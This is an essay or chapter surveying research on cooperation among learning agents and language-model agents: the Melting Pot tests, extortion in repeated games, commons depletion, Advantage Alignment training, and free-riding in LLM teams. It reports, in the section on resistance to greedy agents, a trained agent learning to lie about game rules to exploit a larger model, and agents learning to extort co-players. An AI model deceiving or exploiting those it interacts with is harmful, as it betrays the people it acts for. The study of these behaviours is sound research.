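A robust policy has to work with unfamiliar co-players, and Leibo and colleagues built the Melting Pot test suite to measure this. Researchers may train a population of agents in a game however they like. The test then puts some of these "focal" agents, which no longer learn, into the same game with "background" agents that the test designers trained separately and fixed beforehand. In Cleanup, for example, one background agent cleans only if others are cleaning.

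The raw score is the average return of the $m$ focal players,

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R^i],$$

rescaled so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The low end is often an agent that acts at random, and the high end is often an "exploiter", a selfish learner trained directly on the test scenario. Focal agents are the majority in some scenarios, where the question is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. In others they are visitors who have to fit in with local conventions. A further test fills the game with copies of a single policy, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

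Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of learner, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that received the group's average reward. In Stag Hunt, where players earn most by hunting together but risk failing if others don't join in, two of the prosocial learners matched their selfish counterparts in self-play but scored closer to random play with strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only ever met cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In a game about chemical reactions, one kind of learner did well in self-play because its agents had specialised, but a group made up entirely of copies of one specialist did badly.

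Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones on average, with the clear exception of Cleanup, where only prosocial learners did significantly better than random. The 2021 results rest on one training run per learner and game, so the ranking in any single game could be partly luck. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios and used three runs. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, and Cleanup was again an exception. The 2021 result for Stag Hunt did not hold up, and the game was now among those in which prosocial agents did best.

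An agent can also get a high Melting Pot score without cooperating robustly. The score excludes what the background players earn, so an agent that exploits gullible ones scores well. Leibo and colleagues measured the background players' returns separately and found that they were generally higher alongside prosocial agents. Rescaling the scores can also mislead. In the suite's version of the Coin Game, random play scores so badly that every trained agent looked good, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. And because the background players are fixed, the suite never tests a policy against a co-player that searches for its weak points, as the best-reply condition requires.

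### Mistakes and threats

A policy can meet all three conditions and still do badly once players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in the first round, the other retaliates in the second, the first player retaliates in the third, and they keep alternating. After ten rounds each has 25 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

The pair earns less per round in longer games. A further mistake during alternating retaliation is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection, and a mistake during mutual defection restarts the alternating retaliation. If mistakes are rare, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each agent then averages 2.25 a round, the same as if both acted at random.

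Forgiveness helps, and Leibo and colleagues list it among the things agents seem to need to understand for Melting Pot, but too much invites exploitation. If tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability $g$, the gap $d$ shrinks to $1 - g$. Since $d$ has to stay above 2/3, tit-for-tat can forgive at most about one defection in three.

Threats are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent threatens to defect forever unless its co-player lets it defect unpunished every fourth round. A co-player that gives in averages 2.25 a round and the threatener averages 3.5, while both get 1 if the co-player refuses. The threatener easily satisfies the best-reply condition, because the best reply to it earns less than mutual cooperation would. So the condition protects an agent from exploitation but doesn't stop it from extorting others.

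A co-player has no reason to threaten a policy that never gives in, as long as it learns this before committing itself. If the co-player has already committed, both agents get a payoff of 1 per round. The best-reply test misses this case because it always lets the co-player choose last.

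## Whether behaviour seen in gridworlds recurs in language-model agents

The agents in Gathering, Cleanup and Harvest were small neural networks that began with no knowledge and learned one game from reward. Most AI systems that companies now deploy to act for people are language-model agents, which are pretrained language models that act over many steps, usually with tools and instructions. If the gridworld findings don't hold for these systems, the argument that toy experiments can help make AI safer fails at its first step.

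Specific behaviours, qualitative regularities and testing methods could all carry over from gridworlds to language-model agents, and the evidence differs for each. One such behaviour is shooting rivals when apples run short. The regularities include cooperation getting harder as groups grow, or easier once players can punish defectors. Testing methods, such as Melting Pot's practice of pairing agents with unfamiliar ones, would be worth keeping even if no language model ever behaved like a gridworld agent.

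### The case against transfer

The networks in Gathering learned all their habits from the game's rewards, and they learned to fire because it brought them more apples. A language model already has habits when it starts to play, and its opening move reflects them. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which covers fairness, free riding and the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, and its developers have then trained it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably (post-training). Its weights usually stay fixed while it plays, so it can't drift to defection update by update, as independent learners do.

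A language model also reads the game as text, and very different words can describe the same payoffs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses two prompts for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. One names the game and offers the choice to cooperate or defect. The other omits the name and offers the choice to "cooperate fairly" or "exploit the other person for personal gain". A gridworld network gets only observations and rewards, so it could not distinguish the two versions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether results are sensitive to such changes before they generalise from language-model simulations.

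Language models can cooperate much more often when a game is presented as a story than when they see only its payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, each built on a simple two-player game. In one story, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or race ahead, while a rival state faces the same choice. In the 490 stories that were Prisoner's Dilemmas, both players cooperated 47% of the time. When given only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, about 91% of the time.

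Without a story, language models mostly reach the same outcomes as selfish learners, but perhaps for another reason. They may recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer, or they may have no reason to care about a co-player who appears only as a column in a table. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A language model that judged the models' written reasoning found signs that they thought they might be in a test in only 0.34% of cases. But a model can recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma without suspecting a test, and it may not write down everything it recognises.

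Differences between language models make it just as hard to generalise from gridworlds to language-model agents. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Both faced the same incentives, so incentives cannot explain the gap.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models respond to incentives. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$.

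If all players contribute 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when $p$ is below 1/2 and exactly 120 in total when $p$ is above 1/2. The researchers tested five models across 3,950 games, varying the risk, the wording and the co-players.

When each model played with copies of itself, four of the five contributed about 20 per player at every positive level of risk. Human groups in the original experiment did respond to risk, with half reaching the target at 90% risk and none at 10%. Four of the models still contributed at zero risk, where a contribution helps nobody. A selfish learner trained at zero risk should learn to stop contributing, because every unit it gave away would lower its reward. The table shows the average contribution per player at zero risk under three prompts.

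| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral wording, selfish goal | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |

The neutral wording dropped the game's name, the label "climate account" and the statement that the group must reach its target. Giving changed little, so neither the name nor the moral language explains most of it. The last prompt added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, and three of the four contributors then gave little or nothing.

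Even so, most models did not take the risk into account. With the selfish goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave about 20 at both 10% and 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave substantially more at the higher risk, rising from 7.7 to 20.1. A very risk-averse player might also contribute at 10% risk, so the contributions at zero risk are clearer evidence. Under the original prompt, three models could mostly identify, when asked separately, which strategy had the higher average payoff, but this barely affected how they played.

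I take this as evidence that particular behaviours don't transfer. It also shows that a game with the right payoffs isn't enough to make an agent respond to them. The study covers one game and five models, two of them in versions without a reasoning mode, so it cannot show that stronger models would be equally unresponsive.

### Conflicting results on reasoning and model generation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. The six recent models it tested, large and small, with and without reasoning, consistently defected in four social dilemmas played only once.

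The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the prompts and the games differed. Tewolde and colleagues instructed their models to pursue selfish goals, whereas Huynh and colleagues' original prompt stated no goal. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection always gives a player the higher payoff. In the catastrophe game, a selfish player does better by contributing 20 if the risk is above 1/2 and the others' contributions leave the pool exactly 20 short. Of these differences, only the missing goal could explain why models contributed at zero risk.

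The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that reasoning models cooperate less. *CoopEval* neither confirms nor refutes this, because reasoning cannot reduce cooperation further when every model already defects. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how well its choices served both players.

Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work in which older language models were more forgiving than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This fits the figures for OpenAI's models in *GT-HarmBench*, where GPT-4o cooperated in 79% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 59%. But Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, was the most cooperative model tested. A forecast based on gridworld results would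 therefore need a correction for each model, and probably for each prompt.

### The case for transfer

Those who expect transfer can reply that what matters is how agents' conduct changes after the first round. Defection brings an agent more reward in a social dilemma whoever is playing, so any process that makes higher-reward conduct more common will push agents towards defection. Weight updates are one such process, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applies them to language models. The same push can occur without weight updates, when a language-model agent revises its plans from notes on earlier attempts or when users abandon an assistant that earns less than their neighbour's.

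*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, learn from notes in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played the same map five times, for up to 400 steps each time. Agents had to discover hidden rules, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste, and carried what they had learned into the next attempt. Each agent was told that only its own apples counted towards its score.

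In Cleanup, fewer agents did the cleaning over time for nearly every model. This could be a sensible division of labour, so the researchers also counted how much waste each team cleared. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and maintained their returns. Four other models, including both GPT-6 models, cleaned less in later attempts, and their returns fell. One agent wrote in its notes: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

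In Harvest, every team stripped its orchard before the attempt ended, despite being told in the instructions that a patch eaten bare would not recover. Claude's teams kept their orchards alive longest by waiting for apples to regrow. But after the second attempt, their orchards began to die sooner, and almost all of their agents concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

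Selfish learners failed at the original games in much the same way, so *OpenSocialJax* supports the claim that one pattern carries over to language-model agents: self-interested agents do too little of the shared work and take too much of the shared resource. It doesn't show that the same learning process produces the pattern, since these agents arrived at free riding through written reasoning. Each result also comes from only three maps per game. Ignorance of the hidden rules explains some of the poor scores, but probably not most of them in Harvest. By the fifth attempt, most models knew a similar share of what the different apples were worth, yet Claude's agents averaged 13.5 points per attempt and the other models' agents averaged between 8.3 and 10.2.

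In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents often depleted a shared resource. Much newer models still exhaust a commons in *OpenSocialJax*, although the best ones take longer to do so. The two games differ, so comparing their results cannot measure progress since 2024.

### Selection as a slow learner

The idea that selection among deployed agents can stand in for learning has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a share $x$ of a population cooperates, and let $\Delta$ be a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's. Each agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other and copies it with probability

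$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{other}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

where $\pi$ stands for payoffs and $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs matter. Defectors meet cooperators as often as cooperators meet defectors, so the expected change in $x$ per round of copying is

$$x(1-x)\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,x(1-x)\,\Delta$$

when $\Delta$ is small. Now take a single learner that cooperates with probability $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and adjusts $\theta$ to raise its reward. If cooperating earns it $\Delta$ more than defecting, the gradient of its reward with respect to $\theta$ is $x(1-x)\Delta$. The two expressions differ only by a constant. Selection can thus push a population towards defection just as learning pushes a single agent, even if no model's weights ever change.

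The equivalence is limited because a learner's $\Delta$ is what it would gain by changing its own action, while selection compares what different agents earned. If cooperators happen to be grouped together, they can earn more than defectors in other groups, even though each cooperator would have earned more by defecting.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words, with either a collective or a selfish attitude, and then to turn each description into code. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had studied the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Willis and colleagues could run groups of up to 256 because their strategies were fixed programs that took little compute to run. They collected 9,216 strategies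 for three games: a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which half the group must contribute, and a game with a shared resource that regrows.

In the selection experiment, 512 simulated users played in groups of 4 or 64 for 2,000 generations and copied the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the results after the final generation. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible in the game and 100% is the highest.

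| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is worse than it looks, because the group would score about 24% if all 64 players defected. The total is lowest when the group falls one contributor short, since many players then contribute for nothing.

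Group size has such a large effect partly because of how the games assign payoffs. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally among the $n$ players, so the contributor loses $1 - 2/n$. This loss is 0.50 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64, although the group gains 1 in both cases. Any process that favours strategies with higher payoffs should therefore do worse in the larger group. The results of Willis and colleagues thus support the view that this pattern carries over to language-model agents, provided that selection actually operates.

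That is a strong condition. Willis and colleagues assigned the selfish and collective attitudes themselves, and their simulated users had no brand loyalty or switching costs. The researchers present the results as showing where such pressures lead, but do not estimate how fast. A developer that releases a new model every few months could easily change the population's behaviour before selection does.

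Without selection, the models differed a good deal even under the same instruction. Groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game, while groups using only GPT's came close to the worst possible total. In groups of 64 sharing a resource, even Gemini's collective strategies reached only about 50%.

Selection for high individual payoffs can also increase cooperation. It did so when Tewolde and colleagues added contracts, mediators, reputations or repeated play to their one-shot dilemmas, as one would expect if selection follows incentives. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. The contracts worked much like those of Christoffersen and colleagues, so enforceable payments seem to help language models as well as gridworld learners.

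Contracts helped far less in *GT-HarmBench*, where they raised the share of socially best choices by only 3 percentage points, compared with 31 for a mediator. But a contract there meant a binding agreement on actions, described in the prompt. It backfired in one game, Chicken, in which two players head for a collision and each would rather the other swerved. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

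Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection, varying the size of the population while keeping six players in every game. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its co-players. At 90% risk, the groups then reached their target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes its fair share. When six agents are the whole population, each is compared only with its own co-players, and the one that contributes least always does better than the others. The larger population gave the better outcome, which seems to conflict with the result of Willis and colleagues, but they varied the size of the groups and kept the population at 512.

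Some patterns in how language-model agents play match findings from research on people rather than from gridworlds. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents cooperated more when repeated play within groups was combined with competition between groups than when only one of these was present. This result fits a theory of human cooperation, and a model trained on human text might reproduce the pattern without responding to the incentives at all.

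### Policies written as code

In other work, language models write the program that plays the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Python programs for playing Gathering and Cleanup, and to revise them three times based on the results. Ten agents then ran the same program. Gemini's best program earned the group a reward of 4.59 per step in Gathering and 2.75 in Cleanup, compared with 0.77 and −0.16 for a simple reinforcement learner.

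The conditions were too different for this to be a fair comparison between pretrained systems and agents that learn from scratch. The programs could read the full state of the game and call ready-made route-finding functions, while the learner had hand-picked features and extra rewards for cooperating. The agents running these programs also all shared the same one, which removes most of the conflict of interest, since a program that leaves the cleaning to others is leaving it to copies of itself. Gallego acknowledges this in the follow-up *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which describes the task as joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among selfish agents. The work tests how well language models can plan for a group, and is not evidence for or against gridworld behaviour recurring in language-model agents.

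Gallego's study does show that measures from gridworld research can be useful elsewhere. When Gemini was given only the average reward, its Cleanup programs earned 1.79 per step. They earned 2.75 when it was also given scores such as equality and sustainability, which earlier studies had used to describe groups of learners. Gallego attributes the improvement to these scores helping to distinguish too little cleaning from too much, since either can lower the average reward. Low sustainability indicates too little cleaning, because apples stop growing, and low equality indicates too much, because the cleaners do the work while others eat.

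Testing agents with unfamiliar partners has also proved valuable. In the catastrophe game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target every time. When Qwen3-235B, which tends to stop contributing in the last round, replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Guo and colleagues put five different models in one team and found that Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river while others stopped. The team did well, but Claude's own return fell far below what it had earned among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude soon stopped holding back because the others stripped the trees anyway. Melting Pot was built to find failures like these. Of everything that might transfer, evaluation designs have the best support, but they are also the least demanding case because they don't predict what an agent will do.

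### What a decisive test would hold fixed

None of these studies puts agents trained from scratch and pretrained agents into the same game on equal terms. A decisive test would give both kinds of agent the same observations, actions, rewards, co-players and group size, and then vary one incentive, such as how fast apples grow back. It should compare how each kind responds to the change, because the two could start from very different levels of aggression and still both become more aggressive as apples get scarcer.

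The pretrained agents would need a plain description of the game with invented names, so that they are less likely to recognise it, and they should play both with and without a stated selfish goal. Researchers would measure their behaviour before training on the game and again after training on the same rewards. If scarcity makes the agents more aggressive before training, the regularity carries over without further learning. If scarcity has this effect only after training, gridworld results are informative about language models that developers train on such rewards, and perhaps about populations under strong selection. If scarcity never makes the agents more aggressive, even this regularity fails to transfer.

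It is hard to compare a network trained from scratch with a large language model on equal terms. The network may need millions of steps to learn to pick apples, and running the language model for that long would be very expensive. Giving both the same amount of experience would therefore mean comparing a novice with a competent player. It would be better to match them on skill, for instance by first training each alone until both can collect apples and hit a moving target equally well. Otherwise a difference in skill could easily be mistaken for a difference in willingness to cooperate, as the effect of network size in Gathering suggests. *OpenSocialJax* runs on software built for fast parallel simulation, which would suit networks trained from scratch, but Guo and colleagues leave training agents that adapt to its hidden rules as an open challenge.

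## Whether training methods from small networks work on language models

A training method can work on language models even if they never show the behaviour it produced in small networks. Reinforcement learning requires the probability that an agent would take the action it took, a measure of how well that action turned out, and a way to make the action more or less likely. All three are available both for a network that picks apples and for a language model that writes a proposal. Language models start with different habits, often cooperative ones. But once developers train several of them by reward in a shared environment, each model's reward depends on co-players that are also changing, as it did when independent learners gradually came to defect.

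*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) examines whether standard reinforcement learning makes language models greedy and whether a method from research on small networks can prevent it.

### Three games and a slide into greed

The experiments used three games, each with two players and ten rounds. One is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, but the moves are renamed A and B so that models are less likely to recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. Each player requests an amount of each item without discussion, and if the requests exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests.

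Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. In each round there are ten coins, and each player secretly holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. Each player sees the other's hand before the next round and can tell whether the other lied.

If both players are honest and the one with the winning hand takes every coin, the pair earns 100 a round, or 50 each on average. If both always ask for every coin, each gets five, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If a greedy player faces one who always cooperates, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the cooperator 25. So being greedy raises a player's average by only 2.5, whatever the other does, and lowers the other player's average by 25. A weight $w$ of just over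 0.1 on the other's reward would be enough to make an agent cooperate here, compared with 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Piche and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning in self-play to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All of them ended at the greedy payoff in all three games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two splitting games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started above that payoff and drifted down, so training removed some cooperation. In the splitting games, Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and moved directly to the greedy payoff, so training had less cooperation to remove. In Trust-and-Split, trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

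### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

LOLA was designed to prevent this slide, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. The team instead adapted a less compute-intensive form of opponent shaping that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had developed for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*.

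The method works with advantages. Player $i$'s advantage at step $t$, written $A_t^i$, is how much more it can expect to earn after that step's moves than it could before them. Standard training makes agent 1's action more likely when $A_t^1$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces $A_t^1$ with

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The reasoning behind the term runs as follows.

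1. The co-player wants reward, and chooses a move more often the more it expects to earn from it.
2. What it earns from a move at step $k$ depends partly on how agent 1 treats it afterwards.
3. If the move helped agent 1 ($A_k^1 > 0$), agent 1 wants to see it again and should later act in ways that benefit the co-player ($A_t^2 > 0$).
4. If the move hurt agent 1, agent 1 should later act in ways that lower the co-player's earnings.

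The added term is therefore positive when agent 1 returns good for good or harm for harm, and negative otherwise.

In this example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing at random and earning an average of 2.25 a round. If the co-player cooperated in the first round, agent 1 earned 4 on average, 1.75 more than expected. If the co-player defected, agent 1 earned 1.75 less than expected. If agent 1 cooperates in the second round, it earns 0.75 less than average and the co-player earns 1.75 more. Defecting has the opposite effects. The table shows the learning signals in the second round with $\beta = 1/2$ and no discounting.

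| Training method | Co-player's first move | Signal for cooperating | Signal for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | either | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Advantage Alignment | cooperated | +0.78 | −0.78 |
| Advantage Alignment | defected | −2.28 | +2.28 |

Standard training pushes the agent towards defection in both cases, while Advantage Alignment pushes it towards tit-for-tat. With $\beta$ below about 1/4, the added term would be too weak to change the outcome. Piche and colleagues found that when $\beta$ was too large, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

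Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term can take a similar form if the policy's parametrisation meets a technical condition. They also proved that their own term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only its own. Their term therefore cannot drive agents away from stable cooperation, whereas LOLA's sometimes does. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not help agents that have settled there to leave.

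### Adapting the method to long conversations

To compute an advantage, the training algorithm has to know what return to expect. Small-network methods usually train a second network to predict it, but this has worked poorly for language models. Piche and colleagues replaced the prediction with a group-relative baseline. They play the same game $K$ times with the same random draws, so that every copy has the same hands or item values in each round, and estimate the advantage in copy $k$ as

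$$A_t^{(k)} \approx G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)},$$

where $G_t$ is the agent's discounted reward from round $t$ onwards. An agent with many winning hands in Trust-and-Split earns a lot however it plays, and the comparison removes this luck. It is rougher late in the game, when one copy may be in the middle of a feud and another may not.

Agents also played about half of their training games against earlier versions of themselves, because an agent that plays only against its current self can become too specialised. The table shows the average reward per round over three training runs, with one component removed at a time.

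| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group-relative baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in every game. The baseline makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma because that game has no random draws.

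### Payoffs and resistance to greedy agents

The main results come from eight training runs of Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from 2024. For comparison, the team trained greedy agents on their own reward and cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
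| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did best when playing with cooperators and worst against a greedy agent. Small networks show the same conflict between maximizing collective return and cooperating without being exploited. Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the collective payoff but lost little to greedy agents. Playing greedily against them earned 30.0, less than the 37.1 earned by always cooperating.

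Two of the eight runs behind the 41.6 average ended at the greedy payoff, so the other six must have averaged about 46. In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. They also exploited unconditional cooperators there, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7.

A harder test is to train a new agent to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues first trained a Qwen agent against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen agent began to take advantage of the larger model after about 50 training steps, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. It also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, though in only one run. When the target was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate instead.

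This experiment comes closer to the best-reply condition than the LOLA experiments did, because the attacker trained against a fixed target. But it tested only one kind of attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model learning by gradient steps. An agent that cooperated until the last round and then defected would also be hard to notice, since that gains only 2.5 over a whole game.

### Varied co-players instead of a model of their learning

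Advantage Alignment assumes a particular way that co-players choose their actions, and its training needs the rewards of both sides. An agent might instead find out from experience that its co-players learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) made this possible by treating a long series of games as one episode. The agent plays the series with a "naive" co-player, an ordinary learner that updates its policy after each game. Because the agent remembers the whole series and maximises its reward over all of it, it can learn how its own moves change the co-player's policy.

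The naive learner updates from $B$ games played in parallel, so a single move has only a small effect on its policy, but that effect reaches all $B$ of the next games. The learning rule therefore credits a move in game $b$ with

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right),$$

where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in the current game and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ its reward in all later games of series $b'$. The rule needs neither second derivatives nor access to the co-player's parameters. With an earlier rule that balanced current and later games differently, the same kind of network fell into mutual defection.

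These learning-aware agents first learned to extort naive learners. They made it worthwhile for the naive learner to cooperate, but kept an unfair share of the gain. When two extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate, because an extorter's policy pushes whoever it faces towards cooperation. The agents needed to train with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents to reach this result. In a population of only learning-aware agents, no agent saw a co-player learn during a series, and all of them defected. In a mixed population, the learning-aware agents cooperated with one another, including in a simplified two-player Cleanup, where they attacked each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by earlier methods.

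Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the naive learners as well and relied on in-context learning, the ability of a network with memory to adapt during an episode while its weights stay fixed. Their agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them against one another and half against fixed policies with a one-round memory and randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

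To do well in this mixture, an agent has to work out its co-player's policy during the game and adjust to it. Weis and colleagues tested the consequences of this separately.

1. An agent trained only against random policies learned to find the best reply to a new co-player within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. An agent that adapts within a game can be extorted just as a naive learner can.
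3. Two extorters trained against each other moved towards cooperation, both within games and from one game to the next.

In the full mixture, each agent is both a fast learner within a game, which makes it open to extortion, and a slow learner across games, which is how it learns to extort others. Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the random policies, and also when they told agents at the start whom they were facing. An agent that already knows its co-player has no reason to adapt during the game, so the co-player has no in-game learning to shape.

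Training against varied co-players can thus replace an explicit model of how others learn. Language models already learn in context, and the researchers expect the method to scale. But they tested it on recurrent networks with 128 units, and some pairs of extorters fell back into defection under one of the two learning algorithms. In the experiments on Qwen, every run turned greedy when Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept earlier versions of the agent as co-players. Earlier versions of a greedy agent may be too alike to force it to adapt. Training a language model by ordinary reinforcement learning against a broad range of fixed strategies would be a better test of whether the method scales.

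### Credit and effort in teams with one reward

Shared reward can leave an agent idle in language-model teams too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one language model plays two roles to solve mathematical problems. A planner sets the steps and a solver carries them out, and both get the same reward for the final answer. After training, the solver often returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written.

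Accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, but that is a difference of only three problems and means little by itself. Blocking the model's attention to one role's text and measuring how much the next step changes gives better evidence. By this measure, the solver's influence shrank during training.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the algorithm, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. When the answer is right, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/6 in a six-turn one. Training therefore favours moves that shorten the conversation, and a solver that contributes nothing tends to shorten it. Removing the division helped only partly. Accuracy rose to 78.4% when they also credited each step for its measured influence and trained the solver to discard faulty work and start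 again. Selfishness can't explain the idleness, because both roles used the same model weights and earned the same reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) still lists free-riding under shared reward as an open problem.

Effort can also be costly to the agent that makes it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which each of two agents must pick an option without knowing which one is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out, by paying a query cost $k$ and giving up a sure reward of 0.35, and it can then post a warning. In one test a script played the partner, so that the team succeeded exactly when the language model made its query. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share $\alpha$, so a query paid off for the model only if

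$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

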